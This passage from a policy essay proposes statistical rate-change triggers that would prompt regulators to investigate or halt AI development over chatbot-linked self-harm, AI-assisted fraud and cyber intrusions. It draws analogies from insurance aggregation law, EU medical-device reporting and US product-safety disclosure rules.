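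CMS also quotes Lord Hobhouse, one of the judges, who said that an aggregation clause can favour either side. A developer fined for each incident would want the incidents combined, while one facing a halt above a certain total would want them counted separately. A statute should therefore use one definition for both fines and halts, so that nobody can change the count to suit the penalty.

Insurance law has also dealt with harm that has no clear beginning. The insurer Covéa paid many children's nurseries for their closure between March and July 2020 because of COVID-19. Its own insurers (reinsurers) had agreed to cover losses above £10 million from "one catastrophe". 4 Pump Court's *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024) says the reinsurers called the pandemic an ongoing state of affairs and declined to pay. The High Court agreed that a catastrophe can't be "a continuing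 state of affairs" and must involve a "radical discontinuity", according to BCLP's *English Court decides Covid-19 is a “catastrophe”* (2024). But it accepted that the outbreak in Britain met that standard, given the exponential rise in infections up to 18 March 2020, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision.

By that reasoning, a steady share of chatbot users in distress would not be a catastrophe, however many people it included, but a sharp rise after a new model's release might be.

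### Watching for a change in the rate

Gomez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about standing conditions, because a trigger that depends on the presence of such harm would always be on. For example, a rule might call for a halt whenever more than 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's 2025 estimate implies about 560,000, so the halt would start on the day the rule took effect, and nobody would know what would end it. A rule that called for action when the share of users showing these signs rose 25% above its baseline would not be triggered at first, but could be if a new model was more harmful.

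They propose three steps, in a fixed order:

1. Developers and officials agree on categories of harm, so that they can compare and combine figures from different companies.
2. Developers supply data continuously, not in occasional research papers.
3. Officials set tolerances, such as a spike above the baseline, a rise that lasts for a set period, or a total above a limit for a particular harm.

The last example in the third step is a level, so the approach doesn't rule out levels completely. The general approach comes from finance, where the Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption would be intolerable. Banks could monitor their losses this way only after they had agreed on categories and reported them consistently.

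The EU already has a rule based on changes in rate, which can apply even when no single incident is alarming. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires makers of medical devices to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks.

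A trigger based on change treats the harm in its baseline as normal. If officials reset the baseline every year and acted only on rises above 50%, harm could grow by 40% a year without triggering action, and after five years it would be more than five times as high (1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4). A permanent baseline would prevent this, but harm from before counting began would still be treated as normal. The medical-device rule partly solves this problem by measuring increases against the frequency that the manufacturer described as foreseeable in the device's documents. A company that makes such a forecast before release can't later claim that a much higher rate is normal.

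But the manufacturer also chooses the statistical method and the observation period, and it has an incentive to set its forecasts high. European authorities can carry out their own assessments, but an AI regulator would need the developers' data to do the same. Gomez and colleagues warn that too few AI incidents have been recorded for reliable baselines. Such baselines will probably require pooled data from several developers, without which each company would in effect set its own.

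Steady harm also needs some response. Abraham and colleagues suggest a "persistence check", which would flag a harm that stays in a worrying phase over several assessments. The check would bring a high but stable number of cases to an official's attention without setting off a permanent alarm.

### A specimen trigger

The trigger below is an illustration. No legislature has considered it, and its numbers serve only to show how the parts fit together.

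| Part | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Harm | Three kinds of case: (1) a death by suicide or hospital treatment for self-harm within 30 days of a chatbot reply that, in the view of two independent raters, encouraged it; (2) a fraud in which investigators find that the criminal used AI; (3) an intrusion into a firm in which investigators find the same |
| Exposure | For self-harm, each developer's conversations about suicide or self-harm; for fraud, the adult population; for intrusions, the number of firms |
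| Baseline | The rate in a fixed reference year, or for self-harm the developer's forecast before release if that is lower, plus a 10% margin; later years can lower it but never raise it |
| Window | Monthly checks; a new count starts every quarter and runs for 12 months |
| Error rate | A test for a doubling, with at most a 1% risk of a false alarm in each count |
| Who holds the data | Developers, hospitals, coroners, banks and insurers; a public statistics office links their records and picks random samples for investigators |
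| Who decides | The statistics office must declare an alarm when the evidence reaches 100 to 1, or when a developer supplies no data for two months; a panel of outside experts decides what follows |
| First response | The developers concerned open their records, and the panel publishes its findings within 60 days; it may restrict a product in the meantime; a developer that withholds records can't release a new model |
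| Later response | A product change or withdrawal if the product caused the rise; a halt to training at the developers concerned only if the evidence reaches 1,000 to 1, the next model would share the cause, and no milder step would be enough |
| When it lapses | An investigation ends with the panel's findings, and a halt ends after 90 days unless the panel renews it on new evidence; the rule itself expires after five years |

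A popular chatbot will be involved in more cases of harm than an obscure one, so dividing cases by conversations shows whether each conversation has become more dangerous. Fraud and hacking need a different exposure measure because they harm people who may never have used the model. If AI allows more criminals to attack, the extra attacks are the harm. Dividing by criminals' use of AI would hide those attacks, and nobody knows how much criminals use it.

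If there are five frontier developers, the office will run seven series, one for self-harm at each developer and one each for fraud and intrusions. That means 28 new counts a year, each with at most a 1% risk of a false alarm. If the baselines are right, there will be, on average, no more than about one false alarm every three and a half years. That rate seems acceptable for triggering an investigation but far too high for halting the whole sector.

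The example trigger is deliberately insensitive to small changes. Because it tests for a doubling and adds a margin to the baseline, a rise of less than about 59% will probably never set it off.

### Self-harm

Suppose a developer's chatbot would normally be involved in 10 self-harm cases a month, and the office expects 11 after adding the margin. If a new model doubles the real number to 20, the alarm will go off after two to four months on average, depending on when in the quarter the change occurs. The panel would then compare the old and new models' replies and could restrict the new one at once.

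The specimen would currently have no data, because no public office has the power to link developers' records with those of hospitals and coroners. In Mengesha and colleagues' rough estimates, the share of bad replies in conversations about suicide or self-harm fell in 2025 as use grew, so a version of the specimen based on that share would not have been triggered, although many more people received a bad reply. That is reasonable for a rule meant to detect whether models are becoming more dangerous, but much less so for one meant to protect today's users. The office that links the records should therefore also publish the totals.

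The specimen could also miss harm that was already occurring in the reference year. If chatbots encouraged 1,000 suicides that year and the rate stayed the same, the baseline would already include that harm and the specimen would detect no increase. The developer's forecast is meant to prevent this. Few companies would state in writing that they expected their product to encourage hundreds of suicides, and if they forecast far fewer, the actual number would set off the alarm in the first quarter.

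Even a well-founded alarm would rarely lead to a halt. The panel would have to find that the next model would share the cause, for instance because its developer planned to use the same training method. It would also have to find that changing or withdrawing the current product and delaying the next release would not be enough.

### Fraud

If the office counted cases that victims attribute to AI, the specimen trigger would go off quickly. Reports of such cases to the City of London Police rose almost fivefold between 2024–25 and 2025–26. With the first year as the baseline, and assuming the second year's reports arrived evenly, the evidence would pass 100 to 1 within a month. But much of the rise may be due to changes in reporting, so a rule that imposed an immediate halt could have stopped AI training just because more people had heard of voice cloning and reported it.

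For this reason the specimen counts only cases that investigators have confirmed. Suppose they examine 1,000 randomly chosen frauds a year and find that criminals used AI in 5% of them in the reference year and 10% in the next. If the total number of frauds stays the same, the alarm will go off in about four months. But AI may not have caused any additional fraud, since the same criminals might just have switched from their old scripts to AI. The panel would therefore have to check whether total fraud had also risen. The latest British household survey shows an annual rise of 11%, which would not meet a test for a doubling.

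No country appears to investigate a random sample of frauds in this way. Even with perfect data, the panel would have little reason to order a halt, because scammers could keep using existing models. It might instead recommend stricter payment checks or make banks refund more victims.

### Cyber losses

The specimen counts cases rather than dollars, so a single giant theft like the one from Bybit would not trigger it. A single-event rule would have to cover such thefts. The 25,000 break-ins at small firms would trigger the specimen almost immediately, provided investigators could tell that the criminals had used AI.

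That condition is hard to meet, and low counts make the test slow. Sixteen ransomware complaints to the FBI mentioned AI in 2025. If investigators also found 16 cases in the reference year, the test would take about a year to detect a doubling and about a month and a half to detect a fivefold rise. Each count runs for only 12 months, so it would often end before the test detected a doubling. A longer window would help, but a result that took two years would be little evidence about the models then in training. Examining many more intrusions would be better.

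Of the three harms, hacking is the most likely to satisfy the specimen's conditions for a halt. If the panel traced a rise in intrusions to a new AI ability, the next model would probably be even better at it. The panel would still need a reason to halt training rather than just block that model's release, such as a risk that the model could be stolen or could break into other systems during tests.

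### Halt at once or investigate first?

One rule in American product-safety law responds to accumulated harm by first requiring disclosure. A manufacturer must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission if three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same product model end in a settlement or a judgment for the plaintiff within a set two-year period. The report is due within 30 days of the third settlement or judgment, according to Justia's *Information reporting*, which reproduces an older edition of the statute. The duty is automatic and requires no judgement about hazard or causation (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). Several lawsuits over one incident count only once (*16 CFR 1116.3*, 1992). The injuries don't have to be of the same kind (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), whereas DORA requires a shared root cause.

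A similar rule would suit chatbots well because it would count settlements. No jury decided what had caused the deaths in the Character.AI cases, but under such a rule the settlements could have triggered a mandatory report. (Whether a chatbot is a "consumer product" under the existing statute is unclear.) Three cases are very weak evidence about a product with hundreds of millions of users, but they are enough to justify a rule that requires only a report.

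A direct halt starts without delay, doesn't depend on a panel that could be lobbied, and may frighten developers more. But in the earlier example where one new model in 100 is harmful, a direct halt at 100 to 1 would be a mistake about half the time. An investigation could distinguish the harmful models from the harmless ones.

In the self-harm example, about 20 more cases would occur during a 60-day investigation. A halt to training would not prevent them, because people would still be using the model that caused them. The panel could prevent some by restricting that model during the investigation, much as health officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine before weighing its benefits.

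An automatic halt would also invite disputes about every case near the limit. In the pension case, the trial judge, the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords each read the same sentence differently, with £125 million at stake. A developer facing a halt could have billions at stake, and it would challenge the raters, the baseline and the definition of a conversation. If a judge suspended the halt during the lawsuit, the automatic rule might be slower than the panel. A developer would have less reason to fight an investigation, and the findings would help settle disputes over a later halt.

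Abraham and colleagues prefer expert decisions to triggers based on counts alone, but experts can ignore a problem for years if nothing requires them to review it. In the specimen, the count triggers a review by the panel, which decides what the count means. The panel might still respond to every alarm with another minor safeguard. After a third alarm over the same harm within two years, a stricter version could bar the developer from releasing new models until the panel found that the cause was gone.
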